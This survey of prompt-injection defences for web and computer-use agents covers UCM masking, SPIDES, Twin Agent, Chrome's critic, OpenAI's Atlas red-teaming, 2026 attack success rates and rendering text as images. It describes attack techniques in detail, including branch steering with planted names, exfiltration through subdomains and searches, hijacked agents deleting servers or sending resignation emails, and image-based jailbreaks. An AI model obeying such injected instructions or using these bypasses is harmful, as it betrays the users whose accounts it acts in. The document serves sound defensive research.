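In the bug-repair study, the developer designed the form in advance. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* lets the agent write its own questions as it works. The method (UCM) hides content that a website's owner can't vouch for, such as comments, reviews, advertisements and listings from outside sellers. The agent receives a screenshot with labelled placeholders in their place and can use the rest of the page normally.

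The website's owner decides what to trust by marking elements in the page's code. When the researchers did this by hand for GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com, 15 to 30 rules per site covered all the untrusted content.

To learn about a hidden review, the agent gives the review's label, a question and the type of answer it wants, which can be yes/no, an integer, a decimal number, a date or one of up to ten options. For numbers, it must also set a minimum and maximum. A quarantined model reads the review and answers, and software passes on the answer only if it has the requested type. The agent may ask about each element at most five times per task, and its instructions forbid it to extract text letter by letter.

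The paper claims that injected instructions can't reach the agent, however cleverly they are written. This holds only if the site owner is honest and every element is labeled correctly. The guarantee covers control flow but doesn't ensure that the answers are true.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it on ten websites that the researchers built. Half of the 100 tasks required hidden content. Typical costs rose by 5% to 84%, although about 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less clutter to process. On a copy of GitLab, the agents gave up on four of 41 kinds of task because those tasks needed free text, such as a contributor's name or email address. When a user could approve such text before it reached the agents, they matched the undefended agents.

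To test security on GitLab, the researchers strengthened the attacks in WASP because the original ones no longer worked on recent models. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 17% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and none with UCM. The percentages are rough because there were only 12 attacker goals. When the researchers mislabelled the element containing the attack as trusted, the success rate with UCM rose to 6%.

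The researchers also had a language model label pages from their code, with all the text removed. It missed no kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% of them on Booking.com and just over 10% on GitLab. These labels could reduce attacks on sites whose owners don't provide their own, but they can't support a guarantee that requires every label to be right.

UCM removes untrusted pictures from the screenshots the agent works from, which blocks QR codes, adversarial perturbations and instructions written on a picture. But the quarantined model receives only an element's visible text and some details from the page's code, so the agent can't ask it what a reviewer's photograph shows. UCM also needs the page's code to find the untrusted parts, so it can't mask them in a photograph of a screen or in a desktop program that offers no such code.

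### A well-typed answer about the wrong repository

The UCM researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for ways an attacker who fully controlled the quarantined model's answers could misuse them. In one example, a user asks the agent to invite Marko as a guest to a code repository called "dotfiles". UCM hides the repository names because users write them, so the agent goes down the list, asks the quarantined model whether each name is "dotfiles", and acts on the first yes. The first entry is "malicious_repo", which the attacker planted, and its name leads the quarantined model to answer yes. The agent then invites Marko to the attacker's repository, even though the answer had the right type and the agent followed its procedure correctly.

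In another example, the user wants to give "stefan01" developer access to a project. The attacker has registered the name "stefan_i_am_the_right_person", which appears in the same search results. If the model wrongly answers yes for that name, the attacker gets the access. In both attacks, the attacker must anticipate the user's task and deceive the model with only a name. The paper doesn't measure how often these attacks would succeed against a real model.

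The researchers suggest asking about every candidate and treating two yeses as a sign of tampering. Each question goes to the quarantined model separately, so the attacker's candidate can't change the answer about the genuine one. The check fails if the genuine candidate isn't on the list, for instance because it's on the next page of results.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later measured what false answers can do in the worst case. Zverev also co-wrote the UCM paper. The test has 56 attacks on a network of 28 simulated websites, and the attacker chooses the output of any model that has received untrusted content. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against UCM (about three or four of the 56), depending on the model driving the agent. All the successful attacks used false but well-typed answers.

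They then replaced UCM's typed answers with free text in variables that the planner couldn't read. No attacks succeeded, and the agents completed more tasks than with standard UCM. In many of these tasks, the agent probably had to pass text on but didn't need to understand it.

For tasks that depend on the text, SPIDES lets the planner reveal a variable. As in FIDES, untrusted content then makes the planner's context untrusted, and the user has to approve any later action that might use their account. SPIDES also stopped every attack and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks, with an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. These results assume a user who never approves a harmful action. In the delivery-note example, the user would have to approve the £8,000 payment and could check the signature themselves before doing so.

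### Short hints instead of fixed types

Hu and colleagues think strict separation and fixed forms both work poorly for long tasks. A bug report, for example, mixes useful and irrelevant details, and nobody can tell in advance which ones a repair will need. Midway through the task, however, the planner already has most of the information it needs and may lack only one fact, so their design lets a short piece of free text through at each step.

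The system has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted content and follows the Safe Agent's progress, but can't act. The Safe Agent takes all the actions without reading that content. Before each action, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters, or 200 in one of the tests. For a bug in a calendar program, it might write "The crash happens only when the end date is empty." A separate model blocks hints that look like injections, and the Safe Agent's instructions tell it to treat hints as information, not commands.

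| Test | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 232 bug repairs, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Strict separation | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Twin Agent completed about as many tasks as the undefended agents, though bug repairs cost about twice as much. On AgentDojo, the score for Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains on other tasks offset this in the average. CaMeL's score is a little low because Hu and colleagues allowed it fewer retries to save money. They estimate it would score about 35% with the full number.

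In return, Twin Agent gives up the guarantee. A hint of 100 characters can carry up to 657 bits, and the Explore Agent can send another at the next step. Hu and colleagues rely on the assumption that no text this short can both pass the detector and make a strong model misbehave. To test this, they used another model to optimise 20 hints and added a line to each bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of them. When they tested the copying step separately, the Explore Agent copied the hint every time. Over complete tasks, the attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%).

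None of the 11 failures happened again when the researchers repeated each case five times, so they attribute the failures to chance. But a stranger who can file many bug reports can try many times. The researchers also optimised the hints against a single response from the Safe Agent, because optimising them over whole tasks would have cost too much. A determined attacker might therefore do better. In one failure, the Safe Agent received a hint that a file wouldn't load because a certain string was missing from its end, and it eventually added the string. The hint was a false statement of fact, like the "No bleeding detected" caption on the surgical video, and contained no command for a detector to find.

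For bug repair, these results strongly support the argument about usefulness. The typed form kept about two thirds of the undefended agent's successes, and the hints kept all of them. The security evidence is weaker because it depends on how well current models resist short messages. The protection from yes/no answers doesn't depend on that resistance, because they can't contain a sentence.

### Which questions about images fit

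All of these experiments asked questions of models that were reading text. The same restriction works for a perception model if the planner knows what to ask and can list the possible answers. For example, the planner can ask whether a box is ticked, what total a receipt shows, what the reading on a gas meter is, or which of five warning lights is on. The allowed answers should also include "unclear", since a model that must answer yes or no about a half-erased tick has to guess.

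Screen coordinates also fit this restriction. Foerster and colleagues have their perception model return coordinates, which carry at most 21 bits. But these coordinates can select anything visible on the screen, so branch steering works even when the answer has the correct type.

Some questions have short answers but require a lot of reasoning. Whether a wheelchair user can get from the bedroom to the bathroom in the floor plan is a yes/no question, but the perception model has to find the route and check the doors by itself, and the planner can't inspect its work. A typed output therefore suits a small perception model better when the question is about a single visible fact.

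Text from an image doesn't always have to be reduced to a number, a yes/no answer or a fixed choice. If a user wants a handwritten letter typed up or a photograph described, the system can handle the text the way Willison's design handles an email summary.

Typed outputs fail when the planner has to act on something that nobody could have listed beforehand. For example, an unfamiliar error message about a full disk may include instructions to move certain files before restarting. The category "disk error" omits those instructions, and a list of all possible remedies would have to be as varied as the messages themselves.

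## Chrome's browsing agent: the planner sees the page, a separate checker does not

Google's Chrome browser has an agent that shops, fills in forms and moves between websites for the user. Its planner receives web pages directly, including their images, so it can respond to error messages or checkout notices that nobody could have listed in advance. A second model, which never receives the pages, checks each action before the browser carries it out.

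Parker described the design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, written for Chrome's security team in December 2025. He acknowledges that exposure to untrusted web content makes the planner "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection. Google trains the planner on known attacks and uses spotlighting, a technique that directs a model to prefer the user's and the system's instructions over anything on the page. Several other layers are meant to limit the damage when these defenses fail.

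### One purchase, layer by layer

Parker illustrates the design with a T-shirt purchase. Suppose the user asks for a plain blue T-shirt under $20. A customer review on the shop's site contains instructions for AI agents to open the user's webmail and paste the latest message into a review form.

1. The planner proposes opening the shop's website. A gating function, which receives no web content, decides whether the site is relevant to the task. If it is, Chrome adds the shop to a list of sites where the agent may read, click and type.
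2. The page loads with advertisements in embedded frames from other sites. The full design has a second list, of sites that the agent may read but not use. Chrome withholds any frame whose site is on neither list.
3. The planner reads the rest of the page, including the review. Meanwhile, a classifier scans the page for prompt injection and can block actions that result from it.
4. Suppose the classifier misses the review, and the planner proposes opening the webmail site. A variant of the checking model compares the new site with the user's task and rejects it. The planner gets feedback and tries something else. After repeated failures, it can hand control back to the user.
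5. The planner proposes adding a blue T-shirt to the cart. The checking model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, receives metadata about the click, judges that it serves the user's goal and approves it.
6. At the payment page, the agent pauses and asks the user to approve the purchase or complete it themselves. If the shop requires a login, Chrome asks before it signs in with a stored password, which the model never receives.

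Ordinary code enforces some of these limits. It keeps the agent to the listed sites, requires confirmation before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, and restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, since a made-up address could carry private data. But adding a new site to the list depends on a model's judgement.

In December 2025, Chrome had only a simpler version of the lists, which tracked the sites the agent could both read and use. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same critic and site limits for a feature now called auto browse, but doesn't mention a separate read-only list. Chrome's history now marks pages the agent opened. Companies can also apply their data protection rules to the agent, which gets no more access than the employee using it.

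### The dual-model design turned round

Parker says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic, but Chrome assigns the roles differently. In Chrome, the model that reads the page also chooses the actions, and the isolated model can only approve or reject them.

This lets the agent react to what it finds. If the shop has renamed its blue shirts "navy", or asks for a size in an unexpected pop-up, the planner can adjust its plan. CaMeL's fixed program can't do this, which probably explains why it failed every task in the replanning benchmark.

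In exchange, Chrome has no control-flow integrity. Its planner can propose opening the user's mail while buying a shirt, and the user then depends on the critic to detect that this is unrelated to the purchase. The site lists limit which sites a hijacked planner can reach, but it can propose any action on those sites.

The critic's isolation still matters, because the reviewing models in the oncology and shopping experiments did badly when they received the attacker's content themselves. Chrome's critic doesn't see the page, so an attacker can't address it directly through text in a review posted there.

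A malicious page may still be able to influence the critic indirectly, because the critic reviews proposals from the planner, which sees the page. If the metadata includes text written by the planner, such as a search query, a hijacked planner could use it to mislead the critic. Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains. He says the critic receives no "unfiltered" web content, which doesn't rule out filtered content.

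### What the metadata can't show

The critic can detect an action that doesn't fit the task, such as reading mail while buying a shirt, but not a plausible action based on false information. Suppose an attacker plants a review saying that the shop has recalled its own blue shirt and recommending another seller's. The planner puts the other shirt in the cart, and the click looks the same as in a legitimate purchase. The click would look just as normal if an adversarial perturbation made a grey shirt look blue to the planner. As with branch steering, the attacker gets the agent to do something permitted for the wrong reason. The user might notice at the payment step, but only if they check more than the price.

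The critic could also wrongly block a legitimate step. Some shops email a code that the customer has to enter before paying, so an honest purchase may require the agent to open the user's mail, the same action the planted review was meant to trigger. A critic that knows only which site the planner wants to open can't distinguish the two cases, so it would have to reject a legitimate step or approve a dangerous one, unless the metadata includes a trustworthy reason for the visit. Parker accepts that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that its job is simpler because it only has to approve or reject.

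Some attacks involve no action for the critic to reject. In January 2026, Trail of Bits published attacks on several browsers with built-in agents. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes one in which a planted document made an agent tell its user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The agent only had to read the document and answer a question.

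### Keeping websites apart

Browsers follow the same-origin policy, which stops one website's code from reading another site's data. An agent that works across a user's logged-in accounts can undo this protection. Trail of Bits planted text that told an agent to open a second site, find the logged-in user's name, put it into a web address and open that address. The agent carried the name from one site to another because it had the user's access to both. In another attack, the agent silently logged the user into the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information.

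Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so its results aren't evidence about Chrome. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), University of Washington researchers tested seven such browsers in early 2026 and found the same problem in four, where an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites.

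Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's context. An agent that had read no sites could send requests anywhere. After reading one site, it could send requests only to that site. After reading two or more, it could send none, because nobody could tell which site had influenced its next action.

Chrome's lists are looser because the tasks Google wants to support require it. Parker gives the example of collecting ingredients from one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Under the Trail of Bits rule, an agent that had read both sites couldn't add anything to the cart. Chrome allows this by letting information flow from any site the agent may read to any site it may act on. An injection on the recipe site could therefore change what the agent adds to the cart, but it couldn't reach the user's bank unless the gating function had also admitted the bank's site.

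Neither approach separates different people's content on the same site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user, who then asked the agent to summarise their messages. The agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages, and could send them through Instagram's chat. The attacker's message and the private ones had the same origin. In Chrome, the critic would have to block the outgoing message as unnecessary for a summary, or the user would have to decline to confirm it.

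Limiting which web addresses an agent can open also leaves gaps. The researchers had an agent open non-existent subdomains of Wikipedia, an approved site, with the stolen text in the subdomain names. Anyone monitoring the unencrypted address lookups could read it. They also hid data in Google searches for rare terms, which a site owner can monitor through Google's tools.

For the longer term, Trail of Bits recommends separating planning from content processing, as CaMeL does, though it describes that work as still in its research phase.

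### Evidence about Chrome itself

Google's two accounts of the architecture don't include an attack success rate for the Chrome agent or figures for how often the critic wrongly rejects a legitimate action. However, Parker says that Google continuously runs automated attacks against the agent, and that engineers use the success rate to see whether a change has made the agent weaker.

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes the test environment, a private copy of the web with thousands of simulated sites. The agent uses normal web addresses, and a proxy redirects its requests to the simulated pages, so the agent is less likely to recognise a test and behave differently. Engineers can plant an injection at any step of a task, in a picture, visible text, the hidden labels that describe buttons to screen readers, or the result of a tool call.

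On August 4, 2026, Berschadski wrote that if an injection tries to hijack the agent, the critic "vetoes the action instantly". The next day, researchers from the security company Zenity showed at the Black Hat conference that they had made Gemini in Chrome delete a user's servers on Amazon's cloud service. If the critic reviewed the deletion, it must have approved it. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that the researchers attacked five browser agents with planted calendar invitations, emails and social media posts.

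Chrome still did best of the five. The researchers couldn't make it tamper with local files, and got it to open a malicious address only by splitting the address into pieces for Gemini to reassemble. Perplexity's Comet let them take over a computer, a flaw that Perplexity has since fixed. Google was the only one of the five companies to fix everything Zenity reported. These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work.

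Attackers may also reach the agent without using a web page. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how a malicious browser extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge and other browsers.

### The case for training the planner to resist

If the planner has to read the page, its own resistance to injection matters a lot. OpenAI made the fullest case for relying on training for that resistance in December 2025, when it explained how it protected Atlas, a browser with a ChatGPT agent that viewed pages and clicked and typed for the user.

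In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI argues that an agent is useful because it can work with almost anything a person can open in a browser, so attackers can plant instructions almost anywhere. OpenAI says the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult, so the practical aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. It says prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

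OpenAI's main advantage over outside attackers is that it can study its own model. It trained a second model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to write injections:

1. The attacking model proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's actions along with its private reasoning, which outsiders can't read.
3. The attacking model revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary, before submitting a final version.
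4. OpenAI trains the browser agent on the attacks that worked, and uses them to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

In one attack found this way, the user asked for an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent opened a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers hadn't found.

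In response, OpenAI released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users, but it gave no attack success rate from before or after the update. It also advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Following this advice limits what a hijacked agent can do, which is also the purpose of Chrome's site lists.

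By August 2026, OpenAI had announced that it was retiring Atlas, according to SC Media. OpenAI has continued the training method with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it used on the GPT-5.6 models.

### How often attacks succeed in 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures for browsers and computer use. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covers tests of browser agents on 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The attacks reached the models through screenshots or page text, and the results don't separate the two. The computer-use test had 14 scenarios in which the models worked directly with a graphical interface. An automated attacker refined its attacks on those same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each.

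The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All models used extended thinking. "Probes" are detectors that inspect incoming content for injections. "Auto mode" adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

| Model | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes |
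|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% (0) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% (0) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8) |

The averages don't show how concentrated the failures are. Against Opus 5 in the browser, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. All of these successes, about 48, came from 11 scenarios, in which attacks worked more than 40% of the time. An attacker who finds such a weakness can therefore expect to succeed far more often than the average suggests.

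Mythos 5 resisted nearly every attempt in the computer-use test but failed 30% of those in the browser, so a good result in one setting doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Auto mode, which like Chrome's layers checks both what comes in and what the agent tries to do, stopped every attack on three of the models. However, it could fail in up to about 2% of scenarios and still show no failures in a test of only 129.

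Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can make many attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which also used a graphical interface with extended thinking. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. If that test also had 14 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 11 of them, compared with one for Opus 5 five months later. The improvement is large, though the attacks may have differed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test.

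Anthropic earlier reported that browser attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, with 100 attempts per environment. The rate for the later Opus 4.8 was 31.5% without safeguards, but this was on a new test with different attacks, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the model was weaker.

Comparisons between companies depend on the test. Anthropic used a benchmark of 28 scenarios that it built with the security company Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other developers. It mixes coding, tool use and computer use, so it isn't a browser test. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. In OpenAI's own tests, Luna did better than Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection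 Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates of 2.94% for Luna and 3.77% for Sol when the instructions were hidden in material such as webpages, emails and files.

The 28-scenario comparison also included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic says Gemini's result isn't directly comparable because the model had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

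Low attack success rates have proved misleading before. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting its attacks to each defence with gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates close to zero.

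Those papers had mostly tested fixed sets of known attacks. Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* as a reason for testing against attackers who refine their methods, so its 2026 figures are better evidence than the ones Nasr and colleagues overturned. Anthropic also argues that its tests favour the attacker, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setup and risks detection with every attempt.

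That argument is weaker for content on public pages. As Anthropic also points out, a single injection on a public page can reach every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to target anyone in particular. Even a very low success rate could therefore mean many victims. The attacker could also practise on their own copy of the browser before publishing the injection.

Google's advice to developers is consistent with this. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* quotes Chrome's guidance on WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to browser agents. According to the guidance, it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself" because language models are probabilistic.

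Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, including spotlighting and several detectors that, like Chrome's classifier, try to recognise an injection. Their findings therefore apply most directly to Chrome's spotlighting and classifier. They didn't test site limits or user confirmations, which can work even when no model notices the attack. The findings apply partly to the critic, because an attacker can't write to it directly but can look for harmful actions that it would approve.

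## Turning untrusted text into images: a result that cuts the other way

Quarantine designs reduce an image to words, a number or a choice before anything reaches the planner. Pictionary instead turns untrusted text into an image, which the model then reads. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues proposed it in *Render Before Reading* (September 2026) after finding that models follow instructions in text far more readily than the same instructions in an image.

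### Text against image

To compare the two channels, the researchers wrote 21 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying "HELLO" or "GOODBYE", or writing in French or German. Each model received one instruction as typed text and the other as lettering in an image. The researchers used the same framing for both, gave no system prompt, and varied which instruction was in the image and which came first. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 420 trials on each of six models.

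Every model followed the text more often than the image. The ratio ranged from about 2:1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300:1 for Kimi-K2.6. The higher figure is imprecise, because Kimi-K2.6 can have followed the image only about once in 420 trials. When the models received a single instruction, they followed it nearly every time, whether it came as text or as an image, so they could clearly read the images and act on them.

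### How Pictionary works

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction for the assistant to transfer $500. Normally the email's text goes into the model's context alongside the user's request. With Pictionary, a small program draws the email in black letters on a white background and attaches the picture instead. The user's request, the system prompt and the tool descriptions stay as text. If the model is an agent, the program draws every tool result, because the software usually can't tell which results a stranger has influenced.

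The drawing program removes nothing, so the order to transfer money still enters the reasoning context, where the model can read it. Pictionary only makes the model less likely to obey and offers no control-flow integrity. But it needs no retraining, and developers can add it to an existing agent by inserting the drawing program.

Pictionary doesn't expose the model to the adversarial perturbations that make other images dangerous, because the attacker can't adjust individual pixels. The attacker chooses the words, and the program draws the letters.

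### Results under attack

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues first tried seven fixed attack templates on ten models. Pictionary never raised the attack success rate and usually lowered it. On their own benchmark, which plants instructions in documents, the rate fell from 75.0% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini but only from 100% to 64.3% for Grok 4.3.

They then collected stronger attacks from three sources: a model trained by reinforcement learning, an AI agent that rewrote whole injections, and seven human experts who worked a total of 144 hours. The automated attackers optimised some attacks directly against images. The researchers replayed the whole collection against six models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, once as text and once as images. They counted a case as a success for the attacker if any attack in the collection worked.

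| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

The large drop for Claude Haiku 4.5 depends partly on the setup. With its default prompt, no attack succeeded in the reported trials, and in the logs the model often put off payments with incomplete details. The researchers therefore told it to act without asking for clarification, which made the text attacks much more effective.

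Pictionary prevented only one successful attack each on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. (The paper says each percentage is out of 45 cases, but the figures for these two models fit 42.) Both models already resisted most injections in text, so there were few successful attacks left to prevent. Pictionary gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite almost no protection, although it had cut that model's attack success rate from 90.0% to 49.2% against the fixed templates on AgentDojo. Testing with those templates alone would have greatly overstated the defence's effectiveness.

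### Tests by other groups

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a separate test on six models with 191 documents. Their planted commands were harmless and told the model to add a code to its answer, put the answer in a special format, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase.

Every model followed the first two commands less often when the documents were rendered as images. For the added code, GPT-5-nano's rate fell from 78% to zero and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 94% to 47%. But Qwen3-VL-8B still replaced its answer 78% of the time when the command was in an image, compared with 99% for text. It followed commands more often when the lettering was larger or the image was sharper. Making the page harder to read made the attacks succeed less often but also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

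The gap also shrank when the attacker could try several versions of a command. With eight attempts, it almost disappeared for added codes and special formats in Qwen and Gemini, though not in GPT-5-nano. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the protection as conditional.

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) attacked models by adding a line of text to a document image and revising it after each failure. They agree that text in an image doesn't easily override a user's request. On the commercial models they tested, earlier attacks triggered an unauthorised tool call in at most 18% of cases. Their attack succeeded in 47% of cases against both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

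These rates are much higher than the 11.9% and 16.7% that Pictionary allowed for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The tests used different tasks, and Chen, Tsai and colleagues could try up to 1,600 lines for each case. They didn't test Pictionary, but an attacker could put a similar line in an email, and Pictionary would draw it.

In one test, adding an image helped the attacker. The test simulated OpenClaw, an AI agent, connected to a public Discord channel, with instructions that specifically warned it about untrusted messages. Text-only attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5, even after extensive optimisation, but attacks that combined text with an image succeeded 90% of the time. One possible explanation is that developers have trained the strongest models to resist injections in text, so images no longer have a safety advantage.

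### What reading from images costs

An agent that reads its tool results as images has to recover the text accurately. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues measured how this way of reading affects performance on two benchmarks, without any attacks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair bugs in real software, and in τ²-Bench they handle simulated customer service. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

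| Model | SWE-bench, text | SWE-bench, images | τ²-Bench, text | τ²-Bench, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 87.2 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.0 | 56.0 | 44.5 | 43.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 50.4 | 48.3 |

Performance on customer service tasks fell little because an agent usually needs only the meaning of a message. An agent editing code often has to quote the existing line exactly, and one missing underscore makes the edit fail. The share of Claude Haiku 4.5's edits that failed because the quoted line didn't match the file rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Its completion rate fell much less because it could often retry successfully.

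Models also misread long numbers, for instance by dropping a zero from an account number. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 99.4% of all words correctly from AgentDojo pages, but only 92.7% of those containing digits or parts of an email or web address. Such a mistake could send a legitimate payment to the wrong account. It can also make an attack fail even though the model attempted the harmful action. When the researchers counted attempts with wrong or missing details as successes, the attack success rate through images rose by up to 6.2 percentage points.

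Liu and colleagues found little loss on their original questions, but some models lost more when an answer required two separate passages. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 59.2 to 36.7 and GPT-5-nano's from 86.7 to 77.5, while the other four models lost little or nothing. Weaker reasoning may be part of the cause, since *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models are far less likely to reason step by step when they receive text as an image.

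Images usually take more tokens than the text they replace. In Zhang, Baroian and colleagues' tests, Pictionary raised the cost of a task by 26% to 55%.

### The same effect with sound

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues also converted untrusted documents to speech and gave models the recordings without transcripts. The fixed attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against GPT-Audio Mini, down from 27.3% with text, and 15.8% of the time against Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus, down from 50.5%. Utility under attack fell from 100% to 91.3% for GPT-Audio Mini and rose from 82.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus.

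The researchers call this a proof of concept, since generating speech adds delay and cost. But it suggests that the effect isn't specific to vision. *Do What I Say* (2026) tested spoken instructions for legitimate tasks and also found that models did better with typed ones when the output was text.

### Where the gap may come from

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues attribute the gap to instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to do what it is asked. Most examples at this stage are text. Images appear mainly as things to describe or answer questions about, and speech as something to transcribe. A model would therefore learn to obey text and to treat images and speech as content. Chen, Tsai and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

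If this is right, the gap should grow during instruction training. To check, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues compared four instruction-trained open models with their base versions. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Text, base | Text, trained | Image, base | Image, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% | 26.2% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 69.0% | 0% | 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
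| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 57.1% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

The gap grew in all four, and very sharply in two. But the base version of InternVL3.5-38B already had a gap of nearly 48 points, so instruction training can't be the whole explanation. The paper's main text describes the gap as largely absent in base models, but its appendix shows a large gap in some of them. The trained and base versions also differ in more than one way, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

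In the second test, the researchers trained three open models to follow 12,379 harmless prompts drawn as images. None contained an attack, yet the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. This is better evidence than the first test because the researchers controlled what each model learned. However, they didn't train a comparison group on the same prompts as text, so some of the increase could come from extra practice in following instructions of any kind.

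Training for computer use could have a similar effect. An agent that works from screenshots has to act on text in images, such as a dialogue box that tells it to save a file before closing a program. If training rewards it for doing so, it learns that instructions in images matter. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues expect such training to narrow the gap, whether or not developers intend it. The protection could therefore weaken when a developer updates the model, even if Pictionary stays the same.

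### Refusing a request and obeying a stranger

There is also evidence that images weaken refusals and help users to jailbreak models. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues reconcile that evidence with these results by treating refusal and obedience as separate behaviours, both of which are weaker for images. A model that has learned both mainly from text may fail to recognise a harmful request in an image, which helps a malicious user. It may also fail to treat a command in an image as an order, which hinders a third party trying to command the model.

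Pictionary made Claude Haiku 4.5 much less likely to follow planted instructions, but images can also make the same model easier to jailbreak. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful requests succeeded 8.0% of the time as text and 40.8% as low-resolution images. At high resolution, success rates generally fell back to about the level for text.

Whether a model follows a command in an image also depends on what the user has asked for. In a jailbreak, the user wants the model to act on the image, while in a prompt injection the command competes with the user's request. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing only whether the user permitted the command on a page. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always carried out the image commands when the user permitted them, but did so far less often when the user prohibited them.

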